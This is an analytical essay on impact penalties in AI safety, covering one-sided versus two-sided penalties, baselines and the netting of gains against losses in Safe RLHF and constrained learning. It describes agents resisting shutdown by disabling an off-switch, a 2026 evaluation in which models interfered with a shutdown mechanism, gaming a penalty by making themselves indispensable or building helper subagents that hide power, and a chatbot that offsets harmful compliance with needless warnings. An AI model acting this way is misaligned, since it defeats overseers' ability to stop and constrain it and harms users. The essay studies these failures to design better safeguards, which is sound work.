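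Later work has produced the kind of specialised techniques Krakovna had in mind. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one way of spending ten steps to another, but has no preference between ten steps and twenty, so it has no reason to give anything up to run for longer. This targets the survival incentive without penalising the agent for other improvements.

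*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper, keeps attainable utility but adds an explicit test for the off switch. It studies a game in which an assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for a person's decision, or shut itself off. The switch counts as working if an assistant that waits and is then told to stop does turn off. The penalty is two-sided, since an action must leave a broad set of auxiliary goals essentially unaffected.

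Specialised techniques also have drawbacks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the technical strategies proposed so far reduce performance considerably, and that researchers should establish how much agents resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept that loss. Krakovna's preference for other means therefore remains reasonable, but nobody has compared how much those means and a two-sided penalty reduce performance on the same tasks.

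### Charging only for increases in power

A two-sided penalty combines a charge for decreases with a charge for increases, and Turner assigned a separate job to each. The charge for decreases stops the agent from losing the ability to do the right thing. The charge for increases stops people from losing their power over the agent. A designer who cares mainly about the second danger can keep the second part alone, which is the increase-only penalty:

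| Event | d | One-sided | Two-sided | Increase-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch when idling would lead to shutdown | −250 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Shuts itself off when idling would keep it running | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Wrecks a machine it could have used | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The middle row shows an advantage. One reader of Turner's posts worried that a two-sided penalty would make an agent reluctant to be off, because shutdown removes all its power. Turner replied that this is much less of a problem if the penalty applies only to increases in power. The last row shows the disadvantage, which is the starting point for Krakovna's objection.

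Turner developed the increase-only version in 2020 in several stages, and only the last is one-sided. The first was a two-sided penalty with a single auxiliary reward, 1 for every step on which the agent is active. A very capable agent might evade this penalty by building a machine that limits the agent whenever it tries to pursue survival as a goal. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay constant while its power to pursue its real task grew.

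Turner therefore made the task reward itself the source of value. The agent is penalized for becoming better able to earn the reward it already seeks, so it cannot raise one ability and hide the other. The next change removed immediate reward from the comparison, so that the agent could collect rewards without a penalty. Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if taking the largest reward available in one step is safe. A later change replaced the divisor, because the old one shrank the penalty as the agent grew more powerful. All these versions still used |d|.

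The final version dropped the charge for decreases. Turner wanted the agent to be free to follow cautious plans and to use up one-off rewards, both of which lower what it can still earn. The resulting penalty is

β · max(V_a − V_w, 0) / (V_now − Q_w)

Here V_a is the task reward the agent can attain after the action, and V_w is the task reward it can attain after waiting one step. V_now is the most the agent can earn from its current state, and Q_w is the most it can earn if it waits first. The divisor is therefore the reward the agent would lose by waiting one step.

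The only reported test was the off-switch level. The agent disabled its off-switch only when β was 0.125 or lower, whereas the earlier one-step version did so for every β up to 1.

A short derivation casts doubt on what this test can establish. Suppose neither the agent's best action nor waiting earns any reward immediately. Then V_now = γV_a and Q_w = γV_w, so the divisor is γ(V_a − V_w), and the penalty is

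β · (V_a − V_w) / (γ(V_a − V_w)) = β/γ

With γ = 0.996, this penalty is about β, whether the action disables an off-switch or moves the agent one square across an empty room. A walk of n such steps adds up to a penalty of about nβ, so for a goal with reward 1 the agent sets out only if β is below about 1/n. (Eight such steps would give Turner's threshold of 0.125.) The agent in the test may therefore have accepted shutdown because the total penalty for the journey outweighed the reward, and in that level an agent that does nothing gets the best possible result.

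Turner planned to set β by the usual procedure of starting high and lowering it. This is safe only if the penalty for a catastrophic plan is several times, perhaps ten times, the penalty for the most impactful reasonable plan. If every unrewarded step along the best path incurs the same penalty, only the number of steps can make one plan's penalty that much larger than the other's.

### Krakovna's objection

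Krakovna rejected the approach for a similar reason. A penalty on the task reward makes the two parts of the agent's objective directly oppose each other, so Krakovna expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximise the reward, depending on β, and credited the point to Shah. A proper test would need three outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. The off-switch level has no outcome equivalent to the first.

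Krakovna also objected that a penalty of this kind cannot prevent side effects even in principle. Suppose an AI system in a biology laboratory earns reward for designing new viruses, and one of them escapes and kills most of humanity. If the pandemic doesn't help the system to design viruses, the increase-only penalty for it is zero. The system is penalized for reading biology textbooks, however, because reading them does help it to design viruses.

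This objection applies to every penalty that has the task reward as its only source of value, including the earlier two-sided ones that use |d|. If the pandemic leaves the system's prospects unchanged, d and |d| are both zero. Random auxiliary rewards behave differently because an agent that wrecks its surroundings usually lowers some of them, and a designer can penalize those losses.

Turner largely accepted the point about side effects, but the proposal was meant to prevent catastrophes. It rested on a conjecture that agents with the wrong goals cause catastrophes because they seek power. If that is true, a system that gains no power has little reason to cause one, and broken vases are a smaller problem that can wait. Krakovna was not convinced, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can do enormous damage without anyone taking over the world. The virus example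 is a counterexample to the penalty even if the conjecture is true, since the harm comes from carelessness.

Shah doubted that the underlying idea was clear enough to formalise. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or find better steel. The instruction seems clear only because it lists the forbidden improvements, and a general penalty was meant to avoid such lists.

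Armstrong described another loophole in the increase-only penalty, which arises from using waiting as the reference. An agent spends N steps building a second agent with the same goal. If the first agent finishes on time, the second holds it still for a step and then maximises the reward. If the first agent finishes a step late, the second starts maximising at once. The expected reward is the same either way, so no step of the construction improves on waiting, and the penalty stays at zero. Once the second agent exists, the first can do nothing and incur no penalty. Turner agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine the measure.

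### Evidence from larger systems

The largest test of attainable utility was in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for building some patterns and removing others, and was supposed to leave green patterns alone without being told to. A two-sided penalty with a single random auxiliary reward was enough to reduce damage to the green patterns. According to Turner, the method scaled without loss of performance on the task. However, the test concerned damage to patterns and gave the agent no off-switch to disable. In 2021 Krakovna told AXRP that SafeLife was the most complex environment where anyone had tried impact measures, and wanted to see tests in which an agent walks through rooms full of objects.

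A search of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no test of one-sided or increase-only penalties on larger models. Researchers study shutdown in language models by other methods. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2026 evaluation in which some leading models, working with software tools, interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The paper's own experiment alters the internal activity of a small model choosing between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It warns that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

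The 2026 evaluation makes the off-switch level look less artificial, since models there also interfered when a task was unfinished. It doesn't show how a one-sided penalty would affect such models. Most of the gridworld agents computed the best plan under a known reward, so a gap in the penalty directly affected their behaviour. Turner has since added a warning to the 2020 posts that it is a mistake to think of a reward function as specifying a trained system's goal, because reward works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system. On that view, a penalty that ignores power gains allows a model to learn to disable its off switch, but whether it does so also depends on what happens in training.

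## When doing nothing is already bad

A one-sided penalty exempts every state that scores at least as high as the baseline, so it becomes less strict as the baseline gets worse. In the earlier example of a room with ten features, each intact or damaged, only one of the 1,024 possible states is exempt if all ten features are intact in the baseline. If five are intact, 32 states are exempt, those that keep these five intact. If none is intact, all 1,024 are exempt. An inaction baseline can be that bad when someone has to keep acting to prevent a disaster.

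### Coffee on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any point, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. To put numbers on this, score the car and its seats as 1 if they are in good condition and 0 if they are ruined, give each a weight of ½, and compare the two situations straight after the agent's action:

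| What the agent does | Car | Seats | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers carefully | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steers and spills the coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Lets go of the wheel (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided penalty is the same in every row. The two-sided penalty already discourages steering, and it is also lower with the spill, because a car with stained seats is closer to a wreck than a clean car is.

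Looking further ahead does not help. In an inaction rollout, the agent steers round this bend and lets go of the wheel before the next one, so both simulated futures end in a crash and the coffee makes no difference to the penalty. Rollouts can also produce the opposite error. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps, and the rollout includes the jump but not the landing the agent would have prepared, so the agent is penalized for a fall that will never happen.

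A baseline of inaction since the start works better if the agent began the drive itself. If it had done nothing, the car would still be parked with clean seats, so the penalty for the spill would be ½. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, and then this baseline also includes the crash.

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither itself nor its surroundings. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but not for a system that has to control something continuously. Amodei and colleagues had noted the problem in 2016, using the example of a robot that stops moving while carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues call designing safe baselines for such tasks an open problem, which researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties in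 those tasks.

Newer methods have kept the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopts the stepwise inaction baseline partly because the agent then incurs no penalty for not acting, but this is an advantage only where not acting does no harm.

### An agent that makes itself indispensable

So far the road was dangerous before the agent did anything. An agent can also create the danger, and a one-sided penalty may then give it more freedom than it had before. Suppose a clinic's computer orders medicines every evening, and the supply this brings in scores 10. An agent has the task of cutting the clinic's spending. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, events could run as follows:

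1. At first, doing nothing leads to a supply of 10. If the agent trims an order so that only 2 arrives, d = 10 − 2 = 8, and the penalty is 8.
2. The agent changes the settings so that no order goes out until it confirms it. Doing nothing now leads to a supply of 0.
3. The agent confirms an order that brings in 2. Now d = 0 − 2 = −2, and the penalty is max(−2, 0) = 0.

The patients get the same 2 either way. After the change, the baseline is a supply of 0, so no level of supply incurs a penalty. An agent rewarded only for savings would therefore let every deadline pass. The change might look like a sensible check on spending.

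The trick depends on a baseline that starts from the agent's own recent situation. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the computer in the comparison still sends its orders, and the penalty for the trimmed order is 8. The same is true if the baseline is the starting state and the clinic was well supplied then. Krakovna's proposal to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward makes the trick possible again, because a change made before the restart becomes part of the new baseline.

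Whether the agent is penalized for step 2 depends on how far ahead the rollout runs. Suppose the deadline for the order falls 20 steps after the change, and the designers compare the two futures at a single later step, as Turner and colleagues do. If they look 30 steps ahead, the supply is 10 in one future and 0 in the other, so the penalty for the change is 10. That is more than the penalty of 8 for trimming one order openly, so an agent that wants to trim only one order has no reason to make the change. But if the next evening's deadline lies beyond the 30 steps, the agent receives the penalty of 10 only once. Trimming five orders openly adds up to a penalty of 40, while making the change and then trimming five orders adds up to 10.

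If the designers look only 10 steps ahead, the agent receives no penalty. When it makes the change, the deadline is still outside the window, so the two futures look the same. The agent then waits, which is never penalized. Once the deadline is fewer than 10 steps away, the missed order falls inside the window, but by then it is what happens if the agent does nothing. The agent confirms an order for 2, and its total penalty for a loss of 8 is zero.

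Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted average over all later steps, which has no such cutoff. An idle agent would never confirm an order, so the loss begins after 20 steps and lasts. The penalty for the change is 10 · γ²⁰, which is about 8.2 if γ = 0.99 but only 1.2 if γ = 0.9. Heavy discounting therefore makes the penalty small for changes that take effect slowly.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed stretch of steps and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that stretch. The change and the trimmed order then count together if both fall in the same stretch. An effect that arrives after the stretch ends still goes unpenalized, so an agent could make the change near the end of one stretch and exploit it in the next.

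Rollouts don't help when someone else creates the danger. Suppose a technician disables the automatic orders by mistake before the agent starts work. Doing nothing then leads to 0 under both inaction baselines, and the agent can trim orders without having been penalized for the change. If the ordering system is wearing out, the agent also has no reason to repair it, since letting it fail brings no penalty and leaves the agent freer afterwards.

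A two-sided penalty charges the agent for preventing the shortage. At the deadline, with the confirmation setting in place, the penalties are:

| Order confirmed | Supply | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Trimmed order | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-sided penalty is highest for the full order and lowest for the shortage. Its one advantage is that it gives an agent whose task needs the medicines a reason to leave the automatic orders alone, because the agent would incur a penalty of 10 every evening after making itself indispensable. The one-sided penalty gives no such reason beyond the initial penalty, and no preference between 10 and 2 once the change is in place.

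As with the off-switch, changing the weight β doesn't help, because the one-sided penalty it multiplies is zero. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a system treat a high penalty as a signal to ask its designer for feedback. That would fail here too, because with a baseline of 0, a trimmed order incurs no penalty.

### Helpers outside the measure

An agent can also change what inaction leads to by building a machine that keeps acting when the agent does nothing. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, calls such a machine a subagent and uses a series of gridworlds to work out which penalties an agent can get around by building one. These penalties measure what the agent itself could achieve, so they may leave out what the subagent can do.

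Under a stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts, the helper lets the agent evade both one-sided and two-sided penalties. The agent can be penalized only for building the helper. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing for the rest of the episode, so the actual situation always matches the baseline and the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020) describes a world in which construction is free as well. The agent earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, which represent great power. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach, so the agent's attainable utility rises as it approaches a teleporter and falls as it moves away. Under a heavy two-sided penalty, an agent acting alone zigzags down the corridor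 to stay exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter.

An agent with the right parts instead assembles a helper in the next square, without changing its own distance from the teleporter, and then stops. The helper walks into the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. According to Armstrong, this is worth doing if the walk to the button would take three turns longer than building the helper.

The helper can also adjust the agent's measured abilities directly. If the penalty covers only increases, the helper can take the agent apart, leaving it unable to do anything. If the penalty also covers decreases, the helper first commits to carrying the agent to the red button in two turns whenever the agent asks. The agent never asks, but it could, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Replying to the post, Turner called this gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main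 open challenge in impact measurement.

Inaction rollouts restore part of the constraint. The agent stands idle beside a working helper in both the simulated future and reality, so the helper cannot behave well in one and badly in the other.

With a baseline of inaction since the start, the result depends on the direction of the penalty. Let B be the baseline value of some auxiliary reward, V_A the most the agent can now obtain through its own choices, and V_P the most that the agent and helper could obtain if both pursued that reward. The pair can do anything the agent can bring about, so V_P is at least as large as V_A. It follows that

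max(B − V_P, 0) ≤ max(B − V_A, 0)

max(V_P − B, 0) ≥ max(V_A − B, 0)

The first line shows that if the agent's measured loss is small, the pair's loss is at least as small, so a one-sided penalty still works. The second line shows that the pair may have gained far more than the agent's own score indicates, and an increase-only penalty misses the difference.

In Armstrong's example of a missed gain, the red button is eight moves from where the agent starts, and a short corridor to the blue button passes right by it. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Walking past the red button would bring the agent within one move of it, which would raise the value to 0.9 and incur an increase-only penalty of 0.47. The agent therefore takes a long detour. If it instead builds a helper and stays where it started, the helper takes the short corridor and the agent's value stays at 0.43.

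This works only if the agent gives up control. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could get the red button pressed in one move, which would raise its measured value. The helper also cannot press the red button itself. A penalty on being able to do something has therefore become a weaker rule against doing it.

For the one-sided penalty, Armstrong changes the example so that the helper has no legs and the agent must give up its own. Without legs, the agent can no longer reach the red button, so it is penalized for the loss. Sending the helper to press the button doesn't solve this, because the button gives its reward only once and has zero value afterwards. The agent can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys it, but then it really does keep the ability to get the button pressed, because it can send the helper instead of walking there.

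A two-sided penalty combines the two cases. The agent and its helper must keep the measured value from falling, but they can hide a rise. Armstrong compares this to someone who must keep little cash on hand, and so spends it, but carries a bank card.

Counting the helper's abilities along with the agent's would close the gap, but someone would have to define what a helper is. Armstrong points out that the agent could achieve the same result by rolling a boulder past the red button and onto the blue one, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it wanted something else. The agent may not even need a second object. If it can make itself unable to turn while walking, the red button is out of its reach and it can use the short corridor itself. Naiff and Goel add that it could persuade a person to do the work.

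Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine the purpose of attainable utility (limiting power) much more than that of relative reachability (preserving options). This gives one-sided penalties only limited support because, as Naiff and Goel note, a sufficiently powerful agent can do drastic things and still keep all its abilities. For example, if a helper flattens a town but could rebuild it, its maker loses no options.

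### Safe policies and fixed standards

The most common proposal is to replace inaction as the baseline with a policy known to be safe. Amodei and colleagues suggested this in 2016, with the agent starting from a safe but mediocre policy and improving on it. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road", but they warn that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues would have experts write the policy, which takes time and isn't always feasible.

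In the clinic, the safe policy might be to make sure the usual order goes out. If the agent has changed the settings, this policy confirms the order, so the baseline stays at 10 and the agent gains nothing by the change. A trimmed order still incurs a penalty of 8. But someone has to judge that the usual order is right. If it has been too small for years, the agent may keep it that way without penalty, and if it is wasteful, the agent is penalized for every sensible saving that reduces the supply.

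When people already do a job, the baseline can be what they currently do. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets the reference action come from an existing baseline policy instead of a fixed choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision over to a human. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always hands decisions over. Both options assume that current human decisions are good enough to measure against. Choosing a default in a theory of harm requires the same kind of judgement.

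A system could also learn the safe policy by imitation, but then the policy's errors become part of the baseline. Suppose a learned driver would leave the road 30 per cent of the time in fog it has never seen. The car's expected score in the baseline falls from 1 to 0.7, and the agent can run the same risk without penalty.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied this weakness in a different safeguard. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they often penalise the KL divergence from a base policy, which measures how far the model's choices depart from that policy's. If the base policy gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that takes it with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, however much damage the action does.

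Problems arise when the base policy only imitates a trusted one. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator is uncertain what the trusted policy would do, so it gives some probability to actions that policy would never take, and the agent can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues proved for an idealised imitator that after an unprecedented event, a policy with almost the maximum reward can stay close to the imitator. How close depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and the bound does not tighten directly as training data grows. More data only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and does so extremely slowly. When they trained a language model, Mixtral, in this way, the result was bad though not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they could not test it because the exact method takes too much computation.

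A safe policy can also make the problem of helpers worse. Suppose designers keep inaction as the stepwise baseline but use the safe policy for the rollouts. Armstrong shows that the agent can then program its helper to behave well as long as the agent follows the safe policy, and to act without restriction otherwise. The rollouts include only the helper's good behaviour. The agent actually does nothing, which incurs no penalty and leaves the helper unrestricted. Armstrong therefore recommends using the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts.

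Another repair is to drop the comparison with what would have happened and write down a fixed standard c. The penalty becomes

max(c − V(current), 0)

For the clinic, c might be a supply of 10. The agent cannot lower this number by changing the settings, and the penalty for a trimmed order is 8 no matter who disabled the automatic system. If V scores the supply itself rather than the agent's ability to order it, a shortage caused by a helper is penalized too.

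With a fixed standard, however, the agent can be penalized for doing nothing. If the technician's mistake stops the orders, the agent incurs a penalty of 10 until it restores them. That is welcome here, but in the sushi restaurant, a standard that requires the dish to be on the table would again lead the agent to take the customer's meal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes a baseline used to measure an agent's impact from a reference value used to judge how well it performs. A fixed standard bases the penalty on performance rather than impact, and its designers have to decide which conditions the agent must maintain, how good is good enough, and when the standard should change. For example, if the clinic loses half its patients, a supply of 10 may be twice what it needs.

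Designers can instead keep the baseline of inaction since the start but score features of the world rather than the agent's abilities. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal of this type that would track billions of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A change counts the same under such a measure whether the agent or a helper causes it. To make the measure one-sided, designers would also have to decide whether a rise or a fall in each quantity is the loss, and it is hard to see how they would decide this for the air pressure in Dhaka.

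## Whether gains may pay for losses

A one-sided penalty discards gains. Most penalties also sum over sources of value, moments in time, separate cases or people. Whether the discarding or the summing happens first determines whether an improvement in one place can offset harm in another. Relative reachability discards gains first, so the warehouse robot's easier access to the storeroom did not reduce its penalty for blocking the cupboard. Many other methods sum first and so permit netting, in which gains cancel losses before the penalty is computed.

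### The order of two operations

Suppose an agent receives a harm score in each of two cases. A positive score means harm, and a negative score means a result safer than required. If the scores are +4 and −5, the average is −0.5, and the agent stays within a limit of zero. If the designer discards gains before averaging, the −5 becomes 0, the average rises to 2, and the agent exceeds the limit.

Let L be the sum of all losses and G the sum of all gains, with each loss and gain written as a positive number. Discarding gains before adding gives a charge of L, while adding gains and losses first gives max(L − G, 0). The charges differ by the smaller of L and G, which is the amount of harm that gains have offset, so they are equal only when nothing got better or nothing got worse.

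### A limit on average harm

Netting is a standard feature of constrained reinforcement learning. In this approach the agent has a cost function as well as a reward function, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is no higher than a limit b. Many algorithms turn the limit into a price and maximise

J_R − λ · (J_C − b)

Here J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of learning, the algorithm adjusts the price with a step size η:

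λ ← max(λ + η · (J_C − b), 0)

The weight on the cost rises while the expected cost J_C exceeds the limit b and falls while J_C is below b, but the weight never becomes negative. A negative weight would reward the agent for adding harm until the cost reached the limit. The limit is therefore one-sided, with J_C − b in place of the difference d. But J_C is already an average over cases and chance outcomes, so gains in some have offset losses in others before the one-sided step is applied.

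An invented chatbot shows what an agent can do with this. It receives one harmful request and one harmless question, and has two possible answers to each:

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Comply | 3 | 4 |
| Harmful request | Refuse | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless question | Answer normally | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless question | Bury the answer in warnings | 1 | −5 |

Complying with the harmful request and answering the harmless question normally brings the highest total reward, 5, but the average cost of 1.5 exceeds the limit of zero. The best pair of answers within the limit is to comply with the harmful request and bury the answer to the harmless question in warnings, for a reward of 4 and an average cost of −0.5. If the designer discards gains before averaging, only refusing the harmful request meets the limit, and the chatbot then does best to answer the harmless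 question normally. The chatbot is therefore both more dangerous and more tiresome when gains count toward the average. A stricter limit of −1 would not prevent the trade, since an even more cautious answer with a cost of −6 would offset the same harm.

### From Safe RLHF to a charge on every answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added constrained reinforcement learning to this process. They trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, with unsafe answers given a harm score above zero.

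Their first statement of the goal allowed no netting, because it required a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. They then replaced this requirement with a limit on the average cost, explaining that guaranteeing the safety of all possible answers is hard with reinforcement learning. Netting was therefore added to make the problem solvable, not because anyone had argued that a very safe answer makes up for a dangerous one.

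Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the result "safety compensation". Their illustration has two answers with costs of −10 and +5, which satisfy the average limit although one of them is unsafe. Their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), discards gains before averaging and maximises

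expected reward − λ · expected value of max(cost, 0)

along with the usual term that keeps the model close to its starting point. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. For safe answers it tries only to increase helpfulness, so the model earns nothing by making them safer still. For unsafe answers it weighs helpfulness against cost. The weight λ grows in proportion to the average violation, which cannot be negative, so λ never falls. The designers only set a maximum. Under Safe RLHF, λ falls whenever the average is below the limit, even if many answers in the batch are unsafe.

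Peng and colleagues looked for compensation directly by choosing training prompts on which the starting model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. In further runs, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

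They also compared finished models on test prompts, using the cost model and, mostly on other prompts, a version of GPT-4 as judge:

| Starting model | Safety training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
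| Llama 3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Alpaca rows give the clearer comparison because the two trained models have similar average costs, both far below the limit of zero. Safe RLHF still leaves more than twice as many unsafe answers as RePO (9.4 against 3.9 per cent by the cost model), so a model can have a very safe average and still give many unsafe answers. With Llama, RePO also achieved a much lower average cost, so its advantage there may not come only from removing netting.

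The comparison with Safe RLHF tests more than the discarding step, though Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of that step alone. RePO also has a weight that never falls, and the learning rates for Llama differed. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF model was the one Dai and colleagues had released, not one trained afresh alongside RePO. The cost model that scored the answers had also guided the training, although the GPT-4 results point the same way. The earlier runs on prompts with a safe average are better evidence that netting itself does harm.

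### Successors that still net

Several later methods improve on Safe RLHF without removing netting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test on held-out data and releases a model only if it meets the limit with high probability. This guards against chance errors in estimating the average, but it still tests an average.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) does use the function max(·, 0), with a fixed weight in place of the changing multiplier. But it applies the function to the average cost minus the limit, so costs of +4 and −5 still bring no penalty when the limit is zero. Its cost model reduces the problem by scoring answers only from 0 to 1. If the limit is 0.1, a perfectly safe answer is 0.1 below it and a completely unsafe one is 0.9 above it, so it takes nine perfectly safe answers to offset one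 completely unsafe one. The limit works roughly as a cap on the share of unsafe answers, which is easier to defend than unlimited credit for extreme caution.

Pandit and colleagues chose the average deliberately. They argue that enforcing safety on each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible answers, which would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". This is a fair objection to a rule that every answer must be safe, since one odd answer could dominate training. The objection is weaker against RePO, which discards the gains and then averages the violations, so it does not need to find the single worst answer.

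Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. They line up the new model's costs from lowest to highest beside those of a reference model, and measure the gap at each rank. Their constraint requires

average of max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ

This formula wrongly ignores the ranks at which harm rose and counts only those at which it fell. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −1 and half have a cost of 1, while the new model's costs are −21 and 6. The gaps are 20 and −5, so the constraint value is 10, and the new model passes at κ = 10, the setting in their experiments, even though the cost of its more harmful half rose from 1 to 6. Even a plain limit of −10 on the average cost would have rejected this model, whose average is −7.5.

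Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds in full only when the ignored increases vanish, and they report that these typically approach zero as training finishes. To rule out the trade, a designer could limit the ignored increases directly. Even then, comparing ranks would not prevent individual cases from getting worse. If a model stops giving a harmful answer to one prompt and starts giving an equally harmful answer to another, the distribution stays the same.

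In tests on a three-billion-parameter model, 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers were safe. The new method ranged from 88 to 97 per cent, depending on how much weight it gave to each rank, and reached 92 per cent with equal weights. The best version counted only the most harmful ranks, and it produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF despite a higher average cost. This supports giving more attention to bad cases, but it doesn't show that comparing distributions stops good cases from offsetting bad ones.

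The limit on average cost is still the usual starting point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates it, then makes the trade-off between reward and cost when the model writes its answer instead of during training.

### Safe every second time

Netting can also happen between one attempt and the next while an agent is learning. Write v_k for the amount by which the policy in episode k falls short of a safety requirement, so that a negative v_k means it did better than required. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes two ways to count violations over many episodes:

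Σ_k v_k and Σ_k max(v_k, 0)

If v_k alternates between +1 and −1 for 100 episodes, the plain sum is 0 and the sum of positive parts is 50. A proof that the plain sum stays small therefore doesn't rule out an agent that is unsafe in every second episode. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues don't consider such behaviour safe in practice (*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

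These algorithms do tend to alternate between unsafe and overcautious behavior. After an unsafe episode the multiplier rises and makes the agent overcautious, then it falls and the agent becomes unsafe again. The policies are good on average, but none of them has to be good individually. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) damp this swing by shrinking the multiplier slightly at every update and rewarding the agent for keeping its choices varied. They proved that the sum of positive parts then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero even when safe episodes can't cancel out unsafe ones. They note that driving overly safely in the next episode doesn't help once the vehicle has hit a wall. Their proof covers environments with a finite number of states. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB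 for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) continues work on the problem.

### Saving up for experiments

In the alternating case, netting is an accident of the algorithm. Elsewhere designers want it. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose average pay-offs the agent can learn only by trying them. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its usual revenue at any time. They define a budget:

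total earned so far − 0.9 · what the usual page would have earned

The budget must never be negative. If the usual page earns 100 a day, each day with it adds 10. After nine such days the budget is 90, which is exactly enough to try a page that earns nothing on the tenth day. If the company finds a page that earns 150, each day with that page adds 60 and allows more tests.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm lets an ordinary learning method propose the next option. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that choice, and uses the usual page instead if the estimate is negative. This gives up much less reward than building the whole reserve before the first experiment.

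Netting is reasonable here because the company both receives the surplus and bears the loss, and money earned on Monday can cover a bill on Friday. It is more doubtful when the surplus can't be carried over. Suppose an agent supplies a clinic with 15 units of medicine an evening for ten evenings, when the baseline is 10. This builds up a surplus of 50, so a budget of this kind would let the agent supply nothing for the next five evenings. The patients would be covered if the clinic could store the extra medicine, but if it spoils overnight, they would have none on those five evenings.

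In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extended the idea from bandits to agents whose actions change the state of the world, and found a further difficulty. A bandit can always refill its budget by playing the usual option. But an agent that has explored may be in a state from which even the baseline policy does badly, so returning to that policy may not restore the budget. Earlier gains are therefore of little use if the agent relies on them to take an action it can't undo.

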